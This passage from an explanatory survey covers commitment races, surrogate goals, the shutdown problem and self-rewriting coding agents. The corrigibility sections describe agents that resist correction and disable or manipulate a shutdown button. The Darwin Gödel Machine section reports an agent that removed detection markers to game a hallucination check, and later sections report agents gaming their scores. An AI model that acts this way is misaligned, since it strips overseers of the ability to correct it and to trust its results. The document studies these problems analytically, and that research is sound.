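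Agents that can predict each other may race to commit, even if nobody moves first in time. In the game of Chicken, an agent that works out its rival's policy before choosing its own may find that the rival is committed to going straight, which makes swerving its best response. An agent that commits without first predicting its rival may force the rival to adapt instead. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit after very little thought, when its judgement is worst.

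Greater transparency can help agents prevent each other's commitments, but it can also make those commitments more effective. A country that watches its neighbour closely may discover a doomsday device before it is ready, but throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken only works if the other driver can see it. Clifton leaves open when transparency helps. Another remedy is to limit which commitments are possible. For example, people who make threats usually can't legally arrange to go to prison if they fail to carry them out. Agents could also make their commitments conditional on each other's code, as in a program equilibrium, though they would still have to agree on which equilibrium to aim for.

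Sometimes the parties can replace the conflict with a simulation of it. In an example that Clifton takes from Robert Powell, two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by c. If d is 100, p is 0.6 and c is 20, war is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth 60 and 40. But they have to agree on p, and the loser has to honour the result.

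### Making a failed bargain cheaper

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). Two people each send a representative, perhaps an AI agent, to play a game for them. They may have no idea how the representatives will play. A change to the representatives' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if neither person ends up worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played.

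Suppose the owners of two agents playing Chicken arrange that when both go straight, each loses 3 instead of 10. If the agents know this and care only about the real loss, they will go straight more often. In the new equilibrium, each goes straight with probability one-third and has an expected payoff of −0.33, which is worse than the original −0.1. The owners can avoid this, without having to predict who will swerve, by making the agents treat the loss of 3 as a loss of 10. The agents then play exactly as before, and the average payoff improves from −0.1 to −0.03.

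So the improvement depends on changing what the agents want. Tobias Baumann's surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. An agent gives itself a strong dislike of something harmless before anyone threatens it, hoping extortionists will threaten it with that instead. If they carry out the threat, nothing the agent originally cared about is harmed.

A surrogate goal works only if the other side can verify that it is real and responds to it as it would have to the original goal. An extortionist who regards the surrogate as a trick can still threaten the original goal. There may also be several safe Pareto improvements, some better for one side than the other, and the parties could then race to commit to the ones they prefer.

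### Accepting correction

A realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to replace its utility function, even if they made a mistake in writing it, because its later self would stop pursuing what it now values. It refuses the easier goal for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues list two related problems. An agent meant to learn its goals over time may prefer to stop learning them, and an agent that has to explore may turn itself into one that doesn't explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

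Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong reduced the problem of correcting an agent to a single shutdown button in *Corrigibility* (2015). The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and should pass this behaviour on to any successor. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down. It would give up almost 8 units of utility to disable a button that somebody was sure to press. If the designers made shutting down worth 12, the agent would try to get somebody to press the button.

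One proposal adds 8 to the utility of shutdown, exactly enough to make the two outcomes equal. The agent then has no incentive to interfere with the button, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If keeping it connected reduces the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent will let it fail, and if a successor without a button takes slightly fewer resources to build, the agent will build that one. The paper examined several such proposals and found none that met all the requirements.

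Elliott Thornley argued in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that the difficulty is general. He proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more, which is a problem for designers who want agents that plan far ahead.

Thornley's proposed solution drops the standard assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If an agent is exactly indifferent, even the smallest improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. Under his proposal, the agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes of different lengths, even if one of them improves slightly. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown,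 but can still try to do its task well in the time it has.

However, the agent might want to fill such gaps by modifying itself. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences can gain by committing to behave as though their preferences were complete. The argument might apply to shutdown as follows. A fair coin gives the agent either a short run worth 5, which it may swap for a long run worth 10, or a long run worth 5, which it may swap for a short run worth 10. Whether it always swaps or never swaps, it is equally likely to end up with a short run or a long one. Committing to always swap raises the value of the run from 5 to 10, which is better by the agent's own standards. But it will then delay its shutdown whenever the coin gives it the short run. How serious this is depends on how often an agent would meet such matched opportunities.

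Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take the opposite approach in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), proposing agents whose only final goal is to shut down. People would get useful work from such an agent by letting it shut down only after it had done the work. An agent that escaped control would probably switch itself off, but it might threaten people to make them switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome this problem.

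### Rewriting by test

Systems that rewrite their own code already exist, but they rely on tests instead of the proofs the Gödel machine would need. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent built around a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A model reads the record of a task the agent failed and proposes an improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. If the new version still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

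After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose among them. The improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original agent and 59.5% with the evolved one.

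In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the model wrote out imaginary test results without running any tests. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever it used a tool, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the check counted the tool use as fake. One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. This left the fault in place but stopped the check from detecting it. A solution that didn't game the check scored 1.67. The checking functions were hidden from the agents in this experiment, and the researchers found that such gaming happened more often when agents could see them.

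This agent tampered with the evidence for success but did not change its goal, and Everitt's theorem doesn't cover that kind of change. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have changed its goal, because the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents were outside the code it could edit.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined the system's public logs to find out why the scores rose. If the agents were learning from the failures they saw, a modification should repair the failure that prompted it more often than the agent's other failures. Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, while chance alone would have produced about 16. A typical edit on SWE-bench repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. The paper also simulated a version in which edits were neutral on average and the system simply kept building on the versions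 that scored well. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, almost exactly the real result.

The simulation shows that selection alone could have been enough, but it doesn't rule out other causes. He's test would also fail to detect an edit that helped with every failure equally. Still, the result weakens the idea that the agent studies its mistakes and fixes them.

### What followed in 2026

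Scores have continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that solved 78.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset, though with a different underlying model. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe agents that can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Improvement procedures that evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped produce better agents for grading mathematics. The researchers say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

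Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used a more careful check. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research, and accepts a rewrite only if it raises the agent's score on data the agent never sees. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which the agents gamed their scores fell from 55% to 32%, although AIDE² didn't select for this. Hiding the score used to accept rewrites removes one way to benefit from gaming, but one main run isn't enough to establish that hiding it caused the fall.

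None of this shows that the systems are getting better at improving themselves. To test that, researchers would have to give an earlier and a later improvement procedure the same starting agent and the same budget, and compare what they produce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made this comparison. Only 22% of the 90 had run the whole process again at least twice and checked the results independently. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of their evolved agents in charge of the rewriting, it kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did so better than the human-built agent.
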